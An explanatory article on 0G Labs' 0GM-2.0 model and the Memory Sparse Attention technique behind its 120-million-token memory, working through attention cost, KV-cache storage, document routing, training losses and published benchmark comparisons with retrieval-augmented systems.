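# 0GM-2.0: 0G Labs' language model with a 120-million-token memory

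## What 0G Labs announced, and the ideas needed to follow it

0GM-2.0 is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. 0G Labs, a company that develops AI models and blockchain software, released it on 3 December 2026. It has 35 billion parameters and can draw on up to 120 million tokens of stored memory, according to *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory* (Riley, 2026), an article on the technology news site SiliconANGLE. The "120 times" compares that memory with the roughly 1 million tokens that leading models from other companies can take in at once. The 120 million tokens form a memory bank, most of which is unused at any moment. In Conversational Memory Sparse Attention (CMSA), the method behind 0GM-2.0, the model itself picks out the parts relevant to the current question.

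The company is aiming the model at long conversations and coding agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, opening files and running programs. A coding agent that changes one file may have to trace the effects through thousands of others. Michael Heinrich, co-founder and chief executive, says the project is needed because every current model "has a point where it starts to forget". He says this forces people to repeat themselves and will matter more as agents take on work lasting weeks or months.

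Customers can use 0GM-2.0 through 0G Private Computer, the company's service for running models on what it describes as private, verifiable infrastructure. The service also carries other developers' models, including GLM-5.2, an open coding model from Z.ai. The company announced that addition in June, in a release that IT Business Net reposted as *0G Private Computer Launches GLM-5.2 for Private, Verifiable AI Coding* (2026).

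Two days after 0GM-2.0's release, the only public account to be found was Riley's article, which SiliconANGLE labelled an exclusive. Searches found no technical paper, post on the company's own site, or model card (the document in which a developer sets out what a model is and how to run it). One may exist, since search engines can easily miss a page that is only days old. 0G Labs (2026) gave more detail when it released its first model, 0GM-1.0, in May. It named the existing model it had started from, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, referred readers to a model card with recommended settings, and gave the amount of text 0GM-1.0 could take in: 262,144 tokens, extensible to 1,010,000. Riley's article does not give that amount for 0GM-2.0 or identify the hardware that holds the 120 million tokens. The test results, which put 0GM-2.0 ahead of several better-known models, come from 0G Labs' internal tests.

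### Tokens, parameters and the context window

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. Magic AI, which announced its own long-memory model in 2024, estimated that 100 million tokens equal about 750 novels or 10 million lines of code, according to a statement quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. At that rate, the memory of 0GM-2.0 would hold about 900 novels, and a model limited to 1 million tokens would hold seven or eight. Page estimates vary more, presumably because they assume different amounts of text per page. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis equates 1 million tokens with about 1,500 A4 pages in *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*, while an Anthropic help page equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or 2,500 pages per million tokens. By these estimates, 120 million tokens would fill between 180,000 and 300,000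 pages.

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. They hold what the model has learned from its training text, and they normally stay fixed once people start using it. Models with more parameters are usually more capable and cost more to run. 0GM-2.0 has 35 billion parameters, which makes it small in the size classes that Artificial Analysis uses for models with downloadable parameters. Those classes count 4 to 40 billion as small and 150 billion or more as large.

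Because the parameters stay fixed while people use the model, any information about a user's project or last week's conversation has to be in the model's input. The context window is the most tokens the model can take as direct input at one time. A chat application makes a conversation seem continuous by sending all of it to the model again with every new message. Once the conversation outgrows the window, the application has to drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. If a conversation has reached 1.2 million tokens and the window holds 1 million, the application has to remove 200,000 tokens, or about 300 A4 pages. This is the forgetting Heinrich means, and the model cannot recover what the application left out.

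The "120 times" figure is relative to a window of 1 million tokens, which is about right for the strongest models of the three big American developers. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million tokens for all four of its current models, from Claude Fable 5.2 down to the cheap Claude Haiku 5.5; the older Claude Opus 4.1 had 200,000. The developer page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a total of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input and up to 128,000 can be the model's answer. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented its successor as the company's new frontier model. The successor has the same limits, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a listing in a software directory.

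Google Cloud's documentation, *Long context*, describes a 1-million-token window as standard for Gemini models. It predates Gemini 4 Argon, which Google introduced in October as its latest frontier model (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*), but the window is still about the same size. Argon's window holds 1,048,576 tokens, shared between the input, the model's reasoning and its answer, according to a news item on the launch (杨, 2026, *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*).

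### Why a longer window costs so much

The main obstacle to building a context window of 120 million tokens is attention, the operation a model uses to weigh earlier tokens when it produces the next one.

For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like a label to match it against, and the value like the content filed under that label. To process the token at position $t$, the model multiplies its query $q_t$ with the key $k_i$ of each token up to that point, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The sum is a score for how well the two match. The model then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the values $v_i$ in those proportions:

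$$w_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{i \le t} w_{ti}\, v_i$$

Here $d$ is the length of each query and key list, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a manageable range. The result $o_t$ is the information that the token at position $t$ receives from the text before it. In "Ana filled the kettle, and soon it whistled", the key for "kettle" should match the query for "it" better than the key for "Ana" does, so that most of the mixture comes from "kettle". A model typically repeats this operation in dozens of layers.

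Full attention compares each token with itself and every token before it, as the survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. A text of four tokens therefore needs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 comparisons, and a text of $n$ tokens needs $n(n+1)/2$, which is close to $n^2/2$ for long texts. Doubling a text from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens almost exactly quadruples the comparisons, from 500,500 to 2,001,000. Going from 1 million to 120 million tokens multiplies the length by 120 and the comparisons by about 14,400, from about 500 billion to about 7.2 quadrillion in each layer.

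The model also needs storage, which grows at a different rate. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the model can compute them once and keep them in a store called the KV cache. Without the cache, it would have to recompute the keys and values of the entire text for every word of an answer. With it, the model only has to compute a query, key and value for the newest token, though it must still compare that query with every stored key. The researcher Chen Zhang explains in a blog post that the cache grows in direct proportion to the text, so doubling the text doubles the cache.

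The KV cache grows in proportion to the length of the context, and for speed it normally stays in the memory built into the GPU, the chip that runs the model. That memory is scarce and expensive. According to the Magic AI statement that Willison quoted, running Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, with a 100-million-token context would take 638 of Nvidia's H100 chips for each user, just to store the cache. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the cache would take up about 51 terabytes, or half a megabyte per token. At that rate, 1 million tokens would need six or seven chips, and 120 million would need about 766. Magic AI was promoting an alternative and chose a very large model from 2024 for the comparison. A smaller model needs less memory per token, and engineers have found ways to shrink the cache. Even a cache a tenth the size would occupy about 77 chips for one user's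 120 million tokens.

Customers already pay more per token for long inputs. TrustList gives GPT-6.2 Astra's input price as $8 per million tokens, but a request with more than 272,000 input tokens is charged double for all of its input and one and a half times the normal rate for the answer. Sending 270,000 tokens therefore costs $2.16, while sending 900,000 costs $14.40, nearly seven times as much for a little over three times the text. Input that OpenAI still has cached from an earlier request has a base price of only $0.40 per million tokens. 0G Labs advertised the same saving with 0GM-1.0, where reloading a 200,000-token codebase from the cache cost about one cent.

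### Reading only part of the text

Most of a long history has nothing to do with any given question, so many applications leave it outside the model and fetch only what they need. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a separate search system finds passages and places their text in the model's context window. A simple version works like this:

1. A program cuts the stored documents or messages into passages of perhaps a few hundred tokens.
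2. A second, smaller model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program saves the vectors in a database.
3. When a question comes in, the same small model turns it into a vector too, and the database returns the passages whose vectors lie closest, say the best ten.
4. The application pastes the text of those ten passages into the context window together with the question, and the language model writes an answer from them.

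The method takes little compute and puts no fixed limit on the size of the store. A 120-million-token history divides into 300,000 passages of 400 tokens each. Ten passages total 4,000 tokens, which any current model can handle easily.

Problems arise when the answer is spread across several messages. Suppose an engineer has been writing to an assistant for a year. In February a message mentioned that the billing system reads its prices from a database named Heron. In June another mentioned that Heron had moved to rack B4. Yesterday a notice arrived that Thursday's outage would take down rack B4, and now the engineer asks whether the outage will affect billing. The search should find the notice because it is about the outage, and it has a fair chance of finding the February message because it is about billing. The June message mentions neither, so it scores low, and if the history contains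 dozens of other messages about billing, those fill the ten places. The language model then receives the notice and the February message, but not the June message that connects them.

Researchers call this a multi-hop question because answering it requires connecting two or more separate facts. The search fails because it scores each passage against the question alone, and the June message becomes relevant only to someone who has already read the February one. A developer can solve this by having the system search again using what it found the first time. A second search for "Heron" would find the missing message. Riley reports 0G Labs' argument that RAG systems can have difficulty with details scattered across a long history. That criticism is fair for a single search but weaker for systems that search repeatedly.

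An earlier project under the same Zero Gravity name, 0G Foundation's *0GMem*, tried to fix the search with an add-on memory outside the model. As text comes in, it records people and things, the order of events, causes and negations, so that a later search can use these as well as similarity of meaning. Its developers report 88.67% accuracy on LoCoMo, a set of 1,986 questions about long conversations.

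0GM-2.0 moves the selection into the model, starting from sparse attention, which restricts attention to a selected part of the earlier tokens. Some versions follow a fixed pattern. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* illustrates one in which each token attends only to the four most recent tokens and the first token of the text. Other versions choose the tokens at each step according to their content. If a model picks 2,000 tokens out of a million, it makes 2,000 full comparisons for the next token instead of the million that full attention would make, plus the work of choosing them.

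This saves computation but usually not memory. Any token might matter next, so the keys and values of all of them have to stay available. LMSYS's *HiSparse* (2026), a post on speeding up such models, points out that in practice the full context's cache still has to stay in GPU memory, even though the model uses only a small part of it at each step. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats sparse attention as changing which parts of the memory a model reads, not how much the memory can hold. To reach 120 million tokens, a design also has to make the stored keys and values much smaller or keep most of them in storage cheaper than GPU memory.

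## How Memory Sparse Attention stores and finds information

Memory Sparse Attention (MSA) makes the stored keys and values much smaller and keeps most of them outside GPU memory. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), from EverMind, Shanda Group and Peking University, describe the method and a working model that uses it in *MSA*. They built the model by further training a backbone, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 4 billion parameters. The sizes below are for the 4-billion-parameter version unless stated otherwise.

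MSA treats the memory bank as a collection of documents, such as web pages, code files or messages. The model processes each document once, before any question arrives, and the system saves a compressed version. When a question comes in, a trained part of the model called the router scores the saved documents for relevance. The model then attends to the compressed versions of the 16 highest-scoring documents together with the question. For harder questions, the system also fetches the full text of a few documents and repeats the search.

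### Encoding the documents

At each layer, a language model represents every token by a list of numbers, the token's hidden state. To get a key and a value, ordinary attention multiplies the hidden state by two trained tables of numbers. MSA adds a third table, which produces a routing key:

$$K_{i,h} = H_i W_K^h, \qquad V_{i,h} = H_i W_V^h, \qquad K^R_{i,h} = H_i W_{K^R}^h$$

$H_i$ contains the hidden states of document $i$, one row per token. The tables $W_K^h$ and $W_V^h$ come with the backbone, while $W_{K^R}^h$ is new and starts from random values. Each layer runs attention several times in parallel with different tables, and each run is called a head, labeled $h$. The model card, EverMind-AI's *MSA-4B*, lists 8 key-value heads and 32 query heads per layer, so four query heads share each set of keys and values.

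The system then cuts each document into chunks of 64 tokens and separately averages the keys, values and routing keys in each chunk, number by number. A bar over a letter marks the averaged version, so $\bar K^R_{ij,h}$ is the average routing key of chunk $j$ in document $i$ for head $h$. A 640-token document then has 10 keys per head instead of 640.

During this encoding, a token can attend only to earlier tokens in its own document, which keeps the amount of computation manageable. If documents average 1,000 tokens, 100 million tokens make 100,000 documents, and encoding them takes about 50 billion comparisons in each layer. Full attention over the same text as a single sequence would take about 5 quadrillion, or 100,000 times as many. According to TechTalks' *How Memory Sparse Attention scales LLM memory to 100 million tokens*, separate encoding also lets developers change one document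 and recompute its keys and values without touching the rest of the store.

The disadvantage is that no document's stored version can draw on another document. Suppose one message reads "Heron is due for an upgrade" and the next reads "We moved it to rack B4 this morning". If the system stores them as separate documents, the keys for "it" in the second message contain nothing about Heron, and a search for Heron may miss that message. Storing the two messages together would solve this case, so how a developer divides a history into documents matters. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that MSA struggles when an answer depends on closely linked pieces of evidence in several documents.

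### Choosing 16 documents

When a question arrives, the model computes hidden states $H_q$ for its tokens. Another new table turns these into routing queries, $Q^R_{q,h} = H_q W_{Q^R}^h$. The router compares the routing query of each token in the question with the average routing key of each chunk in memory:

$$S_{ij} = \max_{t}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{h}\ \cos\!\big((Q^R_{q,h})_t,\ \bar K^R_{ij,h}\big), \qquad s_i = \max_j S_{ij}$$

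Here $t$ is a token of the question, $S_{ij}$ is the score of chunk $j$ in document $i$, and $s_i$ is the score of the whole document. The function $\cos$ is cosine similarity, the same product that attention uses to match a query with a key, divided by the lengths of the two lists when drawn as arrows:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, however large their numbers are.

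Suppose there are two heads and, for one chunk, the word "rack" in the question has similarities of 0.2 and 0.4, while "billing" has 0.9 and 0.5. Averaged over the heads, these are 0.3 for "rack" and 0.7 for "billing", so the chunk's score is the higher average, 0.7. If the document's other chunks score 0.1 and 0.3, the document's score is also 0.7. The summary in the code repository, EverMind-AI's *MSA*, also puts the mean over heads before the maximum over the question's tokens.

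Taking the maximum lets one relevant passage bring in a long document that is otherwise about something else. It also somewhat favors long documents, since each extra chunk is another chance at a high score.

Averaging within chunks is more of a problem for small details. Suppose one token's routing key matches the question perfectly, while the other 63 in its chunk are equally long but at right angles to the question and to each other. The similarity between the question and the chunk's average is then only 1/8. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Recursive Sparse Attention* that an averaged key is generally a poor guide to how much attention its tokens would receive. Their method trains a small network to compute the summary key instead. MSA keeps the plain average, but the similarity is probably higher than 1/8 in most cases, because by the later layers each token's hidden state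 already reflects the text before it. Many tokens in a passage about billing can therefore have routing keys that point toward billing, and training can strengthen this tendency. A name or number that appears once in a chunk about something else is still at risk of being missed.

The router then takes the $k$ documents with the highest scores, where $k$ is 16. The model places their compressed keys and values in front of the question's own:

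$$K_{\text{ctx}} = \big[\{\bar K_i\}_{i\in\mathcal I};\ K_q\big], \qquad V_{\text{ctx}} = \big[\{\bar V_i\}_{i\in\mathcal I};\ V_q\big], \qquad \text{Output} = \text{Attention}(Q_q,\ K_{\text{ctx}},\ V_{\text{ctx}})$$

The set $\mathcal I$ contains the numbers of the 16 chosen documents. $Q_q$, $K_q$ and $V_q$ are the ordinary queries, keys and values of the question and of the answer so far, and square brackets join lists end to end. The model then uses standard attention. If the chosen documents average 640 tokens, they add 160 entries to the context, whether the memory bank holds 1 million tokens or 100 million.

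Only the later 18 of the model's 36 layers use the memory. In the first 18, the question attends only to itself and the answer so far. Chen and colleagues explain that the hidden states in early layers do not yet capture enough of the text's meaning for a useful search. This is plausible, since early layers have done little to combine words into larger ideas. They describe this limitation as an empirical finding, though restricting the search to later layers is not among the four design choices they tested by removal. Each of the later layers does its own routing, so different layers can select different documents. The restriction also halves the storage, because nothing has to be stored for the first 18 layers.

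### Why position numbers start again at zero

Word order matters in language, so a model needs to know where each token stands. Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, then the score between a query at position $t$ and a key at position $j$ is

$$(R_t\,q)\cdot(R_j\,k) = q\cdot R_{j-t}\,k$$

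Only the distance between the two positions, $t-j$, affects the result. The phrase "the old database" therefore works the same way at the start of a text as 10,000 tokens later.

A model learns to handle only the distances between tokens that occur in its training texts. When the input is much longer, attention has to work with distances that were absent from training, and its scores become unreliable. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on texts of 32,000 tokens and extended its range with YaRN, a standard method that slows some of the rotations. At 1 million tokens, the model scored 1.6 out of 100 on RULER, a set of tests about finding information in long texts. The longest examples in MSA's training had 64,000 tokens, so with consecutive numbering, the last tokens of a 100-million-token memory would have positions about 1,560 times the highest in training.

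MSA avoids this by restarting the count at zero in every document, so a token's number depends only on its place in its own document. The ten-thousandth document looks just like the first, as TechTalks puts it, and adding a million documents creates no new position numbers. The only condition is that no single document is longer than the training texts.

The question's first token gets position $k$, the number of selected documents, which is 16. A 20-token question occupies positions 16 to 35, and the answer continues from 36. This way the model treats the question as coming after the retrieved material, and the position numbers stay small however large the memory bank is.

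The method discards the order of the documents. If one message lists a database on rack A1 and a later one lists it on rack B4, the position numbers don't show which message is newer. The model can determine the order only from dates or other clues in the text. This hardly matters for an encyclopedia, but it matters in a long conversation, where later statements often replace earlier ones.

Restarting the count is common in this kind of system, but it is not enough on its own. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes BlockSearch, a small model that also restarts positions in each document and is designed to find the one document in a collection that answers a question. On MS MARCO, a set of real web-search questions, it succeeded 95.8% of the time with about 45,000 tokens of documents, but only 0.2% of the time with about a million.

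The researchers traced the collapse to what they call attention dilution. Attention weights must add up to 1, so irrelevant tokens take a growing share of the total as their number rises, even if each has a low score. If the one relevant token scores 10 and every other token scores 0, the relevant token's weight is $e^{10}/(e^{10}+n)$, where $n$ is the number of other tokens. Its weight is 96% with 1,000 other tokens, 2% with a million and 0.02% with 100 million. In BlockSearch, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew.

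Gollapudi and colleagues then let only selected documents take part in attention at some layers, and adjusted the scores for the size of the collection. Success at a million tokens rose from 0.2% to 20.0%, about the same as a conventional search model trained on the same data. This supports MSA's design, which admits only 16 documents and so keeps dilution from growing with the memory. But as the memory grows, the router has to pick those 16 from more documents, and it becomes more likely that some irrelevant ones will outscore the right one. The conventional search model had the same problem, and its success rate fell from 38.5% to 20.2% when the collection doubled from 5,000 to 10,000 documents.

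### Training the router

The tables $W_{K^R}^h$ and $W_{Q^R}^h$ start out random, so at first the router selects documents at random too. As the formulas stand, errors in the answer cannot train these tables directly. A model normally learns through small changes to its parameters that reduce the error in its output, but a slight change in a document's score usually leaves the same 16 documents selected. The answer then stays the same, so it can't be used to work out which way to adjust the score. The scores also play no part in the attention formula after selection. Wang and colleagues state the same limitation for their own method, in which no learning signal passes through the selection step.

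MSA therefore needs training questions with known relevant documents, and a separate loss, a number that is large when the router does badly:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i^+/\tau}}{e^{s_i^+/\tau}+\sum_{j\in\mathcal N} e^{s_{i,j}^-/\tau}}, \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{aux}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i\in\mathcal P}\,(-\log p_i)$$

The set $\mathcal P$ contains the documents relevant to a question, and $\mathcal N$ contains the irrelevant ones. Relevant document $i$ has the score $s_i^+$, and $s_{i,j}^-$ is the score of the irrelevant document $j$ that it is compared with. The fraction $p_i$ is close to 1 when document $i$ scores well above all the irrelevant ones. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in score affect $p_i$. This loss is contrastive, so the router can reduce it only by scoring relevant documents above irrelevant ones.

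Unsigned Chinese-language notes on the released code, also titled *MSA*, give a temperature of 0.1. At that temperature, if the relevant document scores 0.8 and three irrelevant ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the fraction $p_i$ is 0.94 and the loss is about 0.06. If the relevant document and the highest-scoring irrelevant one swap scores, the fraction drops to 0.05 and the loss rises to about 3.1, so training changes the router much more.

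The model also has to learn to use what the router finds. For this, Chen and colleagues trained it in generative retrieval: given a question and a set of documents, the model writes out the identification numbers of the relevant ones. The usual language-model loss, $\mathcal L_{\text{LLM}}$, measures how well it predicts each token of that output. The training combined the two losses in two phases:

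| Phase | Total loss | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | $0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{LLM}} + \mathcal L_{\text{aux}}$ | 0.0001 |
| Main training | $\mathcal L_{\text{LLM}} + 0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}$ | 0.000006 |

During the warm-up, a high learning rate makes each adjustment large and the routing loss has a heavy weight, so the router quickly gains a basic ability to search. The main phase reverses the loss weights, and the learning rate ends up about 17 times lower. Training then mainly improves the model's ability to write the right document numbers, while the router keeps what it has learned.

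The two phases together used 158.95 billion tokens and 17.9 million questions or other search queries. The material includes scientific abstracts paired with their titles or citations, questions from community sites, news stories with their headlines, product reviews and computer code. Much of it is old data for training search engines, so each query already comes with a matching text. The training data averaged about 8,900 tokens per query, far less than the memories the model would later search.

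After this stage, Chen and colleagues trained the model to answer questions, first with up to 8,000 tokens of documents and then, on cleaner data, with up to 64,000. The second round was closer to real use, but 100 million tokens is still more than 1,500 times as long. To handle that length, MSA has to rely on restarted positions and the fixed limit of 16 documents.

### Fitting 100 million tokens on two GPUs

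With chunks of 64 tokens, 100 million tokens make 1,562,500 chunks. For each chunk and each of the 18 routing layers, the system stores an average key, an average value and an average routing key. Each of these has 8 heads of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. The storage for the routing keys alone is therefore

$$1{,}562{,}500 \times 8 \times 128 \times 18 \times 2\ \text{bytes} \approx 57.6\ \text{GB}$$

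The keys and the values each need the same amount, which makes 172.8 GB in total. Chen and colleagues give about 56 GB for one set and 169 GB for all three, probably because they mixed units. One chunk takes up 36,864 bytes in each set, or 36 kilobytes of 1,024 bytes. Multiplying 36 by 1,562,500 chunks and then counting a million kilobytes to the gigabyte gives 56.25 GB per set, or 168.75 GB for all three.

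An ordinary KV cache for the same backbone covers all 36 layers and stores every token separately. For 100 million tokens it would need about 14.7 terabytes, 85 times as much as MSA. MSA cuts storage by a factor of 64 by averaging over 64 tokens, and by another factor of two by leaving out half the layers. It also stores routing keys, which an ordinary cache does not have, and these reduce the combined saving from a factor of 128 to about 85.

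Even 173 GB is too much for the machine that Chen and colleagues had in mind, which has two Nvidia A800 GPUs with a total of 160 GB of memory. The model itself needs some of that space too. But a search uses only the routing keys, and MSA needs the keys and values only for the few documents that the router selects. MSA therefore keeps the routing keys on the GPUs, half on each, and puts the other 115 GB in the computer's ordinary memory, which is slower but much cheaper.

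When a question arrives, both GPUs receive its routing queries. Each scores its own half of the chunks, and the system combines the two lists to find the best documents overall. It then copies the keys and values of those documents from ordinary memory to the GPUs. Sixteen documents of 640 tokens take up only about 0.65 megabytes per layer, or 12 megabytes for all 18 layers if each layer selects documents of that size.

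Each GPU also holds a full copy of the model, which takes up 8 GB (4 billion parameters at 2 bytes each). With the 28.8 GB of routing keys, that fills a little under half of an 80 GB card and leaves the rest for computation.

The table below repeats the calculation for 120 million tokens, the figure Riley reports for 0GM-2.0. It is only an illustration based on the 4-billion-parameter design and does not describe 0G Labs' actual system.

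| | 100 million tokens | 120 million tokens (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks of 64 tokens | 1,562,500 | 1,875,000 |
| Routing keys, on the GPUs | 57.6 GB | 69.1 GB |
| Keys and values, in ordinary memory | 115.2 GB | 138.2 GB |
| Total memory bank | 172.8 GB | 207.4 GB |
| Routing keys and model on each of two GPUs | 36.8 GB | 42.6 GB |

The extra 20 million tokens would still fit on two A800s with plenty of room. But a model with 35 billion parameters needs 70 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, so a full copy on each 80 GB card would leave only 10 GB for 34.6 GB of routing keys. Its developers would have to divide the model between the GPUs, store its parameters more compactly or use more GPUs. The size of the routing keys would probably differ too, since it depends on the number of layers and heads.

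These calculations assume that nearly every chunk is full. Each document starts a new chunk, so a message of 20 tokens takes up as much space as one of 64. If a memory of 100 million tokens held only 20-token messages, each stored as a separate document, it would have 5 million chunks. The routing keys alone would need 184 GB, more than the two GPUs can hold together. A chat system based on this design would do better to store several messages together, which would also help the model interpret words like "it" that refer to an earlier message.

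Search time grows in direct proportion to the size of the memory. For a question of 20 tokens, the router makes about 31 million comparisons per head and layer at 100 million tokens, and 37.5 million at 120 million. That is 64 times fewer than comparing the question with every stored token, but the router still goes through the whole index for each search. Wang and colleagues' method avoids this by arranging the summaries in a tree and examining only the most promising branches. At 100 million tokens, the tree would have five levels with at most 4,096 entries to check on each, or about 20,000 in all. However, Wang and colleagues tested the method only up to 2 million tokens, and a tree search can miss a detail if the summary above it doesn't reflect it.

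### Answering a question that takes two steps

One search often misses part of the evidence for a multi-hop question. MSA handles this with Memory Interleave, which alternates between selecting documents and reading their text. For example, suppose the engineer now asks, "Which rack holds the database that billing uses?" The answer depends on two of the engineer's earlier messages, one from February that connects billing to the Heron database and one from June that puts Heron on rack B4.

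1. The router scores all documents against the question. The February message mentions billing and a database, so it does well and is among the 16 whose compressed keys and values enter attention. The June message contains the word "rack", but so do hundreds of others, and it is left out.
2. The model writes the identification number of the February message, say 212, followed by a marker that ends the list. It could have listed several documents, since the model decides the number in each round.
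3. The system looks up document 212 and adds its original text to the question. The model's input now includes the sentence "Billing reads its prices from Heron".
4. The router searches again with this longer input. A chunk's score depends on its best match with any single token, so the word "Heron" can now bring up the June message by itself.
5. The model writes the number of the June message, and the system adds that text as well.
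6. The model now has both facts. It writes a marker that ends the search and then the answer, rack B4.

The router first picks 16 documents in each layer by comparing lists of numbers. The model then attends to the compressed versions of those documents and writes the document numbers of the ones whose text should be loaded. The page for *MSA × Qwen3.5*, an adaptation of the method to a newer backbone, also describes the model writing document numbers and a separate control program inserting the text.

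The original text is necessary because the compressed version is too coarse for exact facts. One average over 64 tokens may preserve the topic of a message about servers, but it can easily lose the difference between rack B4 and rack B7. Chen and colleagues found that the average score fell by 37% when they left out the original text. So the compressed memory works mainly as an index, and the model answers largely from ordinary text in its input. This makes MSA similar to retrieval-augmented generation with repeated searches. The main difference is that MSA searches with the language model's own hidden states and trains the search together with the model.

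Loading text also uses some of the context space and computation that compression saves. Ten documents of 1,000 tokens each add 10,000 tokens to the input, which must fit in the model's ordinary context window. Every round also requires another pass through the routing keys. This overhead is modest for a question with two or three steps, but a question that depends on hundreds of documents, such as a request to summarize a year of messages, would be much harder to answer this way.

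Mistakes can also carry over from one round to the next, because if the model picks the wrong message in step 2, the next search starts from the wrong text. Chen and colleagues split each chain of searches into separate training examples with one search each. Some examples started from the question alone, and others from a question with documents already added. Because the model was given these starting points, it got no direct practice in recovering from its own earlier mistakes.

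## What the original method achieved at 4 billion parameters

Chen and colleagues tested MSA on nine public question sets, each with its own memory bank of between 277,000 and 10 million tokens. Seven of the banks hold fewer than 1.5 million tokens, not much more than leading models can now read directly. One other experiment went up to 100 million tokens.

### Nine sets of questions

Chen and colleagues compared MSA with small and large RAG systems. The small ones wrote answers with the unmodified version of MSA's backbone, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The large ones searched with a 12-billion-parameter model and wrote answers with Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) or Qwen3-235B (235 billion). Some versions added reranking, in which another model reorders the 100 best search results. One small system, HippoRAG2, also used a graph of connections between facts. Every RAG system ran with 1, 5 and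 10 documents per question, while MSA set the number for each question.

An LLM judge compared each answer with a reference answer and graded it from 0 to 5. A 5 means the two are the same apart from wording, a 4 means the answer is correct but includes unnecessary information, and a 3 means it is correct but slightly incomplete or imprecise. An answer that leaves out a lot gets a 2, one that is on topic but factually wrong gets a 1, and one that is unrelated to the question gets a 0. If the reference answer is "rack B4", then "It's in rack B4" should get a 5, while "It's in rack B4, next to two older servers" would probably get a 4.

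The table gives the highest score that any version of the small or large RAG systems reached on each set.

| Question set | What it asks | Memory bank (tokens) | MSA | Best RAG, same backbone | Best RAG, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Real web searches | 7.34 million | 4.141 | 3.032 | 3.028 |
| Natural Questions | Google searches that Wikipedia can answer | 1.47 million | 3.545 | 3.494 | 3.756 |
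| DuReader | Chinese-language web searches | 277,000 | 4.155 | 3.848 | 4.051 |
| TriviaQA | Quiz questions | 10 million | 4.621 | 4.430 | 4.740 |
| NarrativeQA | Questions about the stories in books and films | 538,000 | 3.395 | 3.638 | 3.427 |
| PopQA | Short factual questions, many on obscure subjects | 1.18 million | 3.433 | 3.315 | 3.396 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Multi-hop questions across Wikipedia articles | 722,000 | 4.280 | 3.330 | 3.583 |
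| HotpotQA | Multi-hop questions that need two Wikipedia articles | 1.35 million | 4.061 | 4.022 | 4.225 |
| MuSiQue | Multi-hop questions made by chaining simpler ones | 1.41 million | 2.211 | 2.095 | 2.647 |

MSA averaged 3.760 over the nine sets. The best RAG system on the same backbone averaged 3.372, and the best with a larger model, Qwen3-235B, averaged 3.580. Both used reranking and ten documents for every set. Picking the best RAG version separately for each set, which a developer could do only in hindsight, would raise those averages to 3.467 and 3.650, still below MSA's.

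MSA scored lower than RAG on the same backbone only on NarrativeQA. It scored lower than the large systems on five sets, by far the most on MuSiQue (16.5%). Chen and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the size of Qwen3-235B, which has almost 60 times as many parameters and reasons better. The table partly supports this explanation, since MSA did slightly better on MuSiQue than RAG with the same backbone. But the large systems also had a bigger search model, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the model that writes the answers.

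The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues give no error margins. The RAG systems probably answered 128 questions on TriviaQA, because 20 of their 21 reported scores match a multiple of 1/128 to three decimals, which would otherwise be very unlikely. If individual grades typically vary by about 1.2 points, an average over 128 questions is uncertain by about 0.1, so MSA's deficit of 0.12 on TriviaQA is hardly larger than the uncertainty.

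### Why MSA beat the larger systems on average

MSA's lead over the best large RAG system depends on two datasets, MS MARCO and 2WikiMultiHopQA. On the other seven, MSA averages 3.632 and the large system averages 3.663. MSA's lead over RAG on the same backbone is more robust, because the best of those systems averages 3.453 on the same seven datasets.

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, MSA probably benefited from Memory Interleave, which lets it search again after reading what it has found. The standard RAG systems searched once per question. Chen and colleagues did not include a RAG system that searched repeatedly, which would have been a closer comparison.

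The MS MARCO result is harder to interpret. All 21 RAG versions scored between 2.65 and 3.03, and Qwen3-235B did no better than the 4-billion-parameter backbone. If the main difficulty were finding or understanding the right passage, the larger models should have scored higher. MSA's lead is more likely due to the form of its answers. The judge takes off a point for extra content, which general chat models often add, whereas MSA had two rounds of training on question answering. MSA also led with only 16,000 tokens of MS MARCO documents in memory, where finding the passage should be fairly easy. It scored 4.023, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored between about 3.6 and 3.7.

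MSA's training data also overlap with the tests. They include 499,184 queries from MS MARCO, 100,231 from Natural Questions and 73,346 from TriviaQA. These aren't necessarily the test questions, and the name of the Natural Questions file marks it as the portion meant for training. But MSA trained on the same kinds of questions and perhaps on some of the same documents, so its scores on these three datasets are weaker evidence of how it would do on a company's code or a user's messages.

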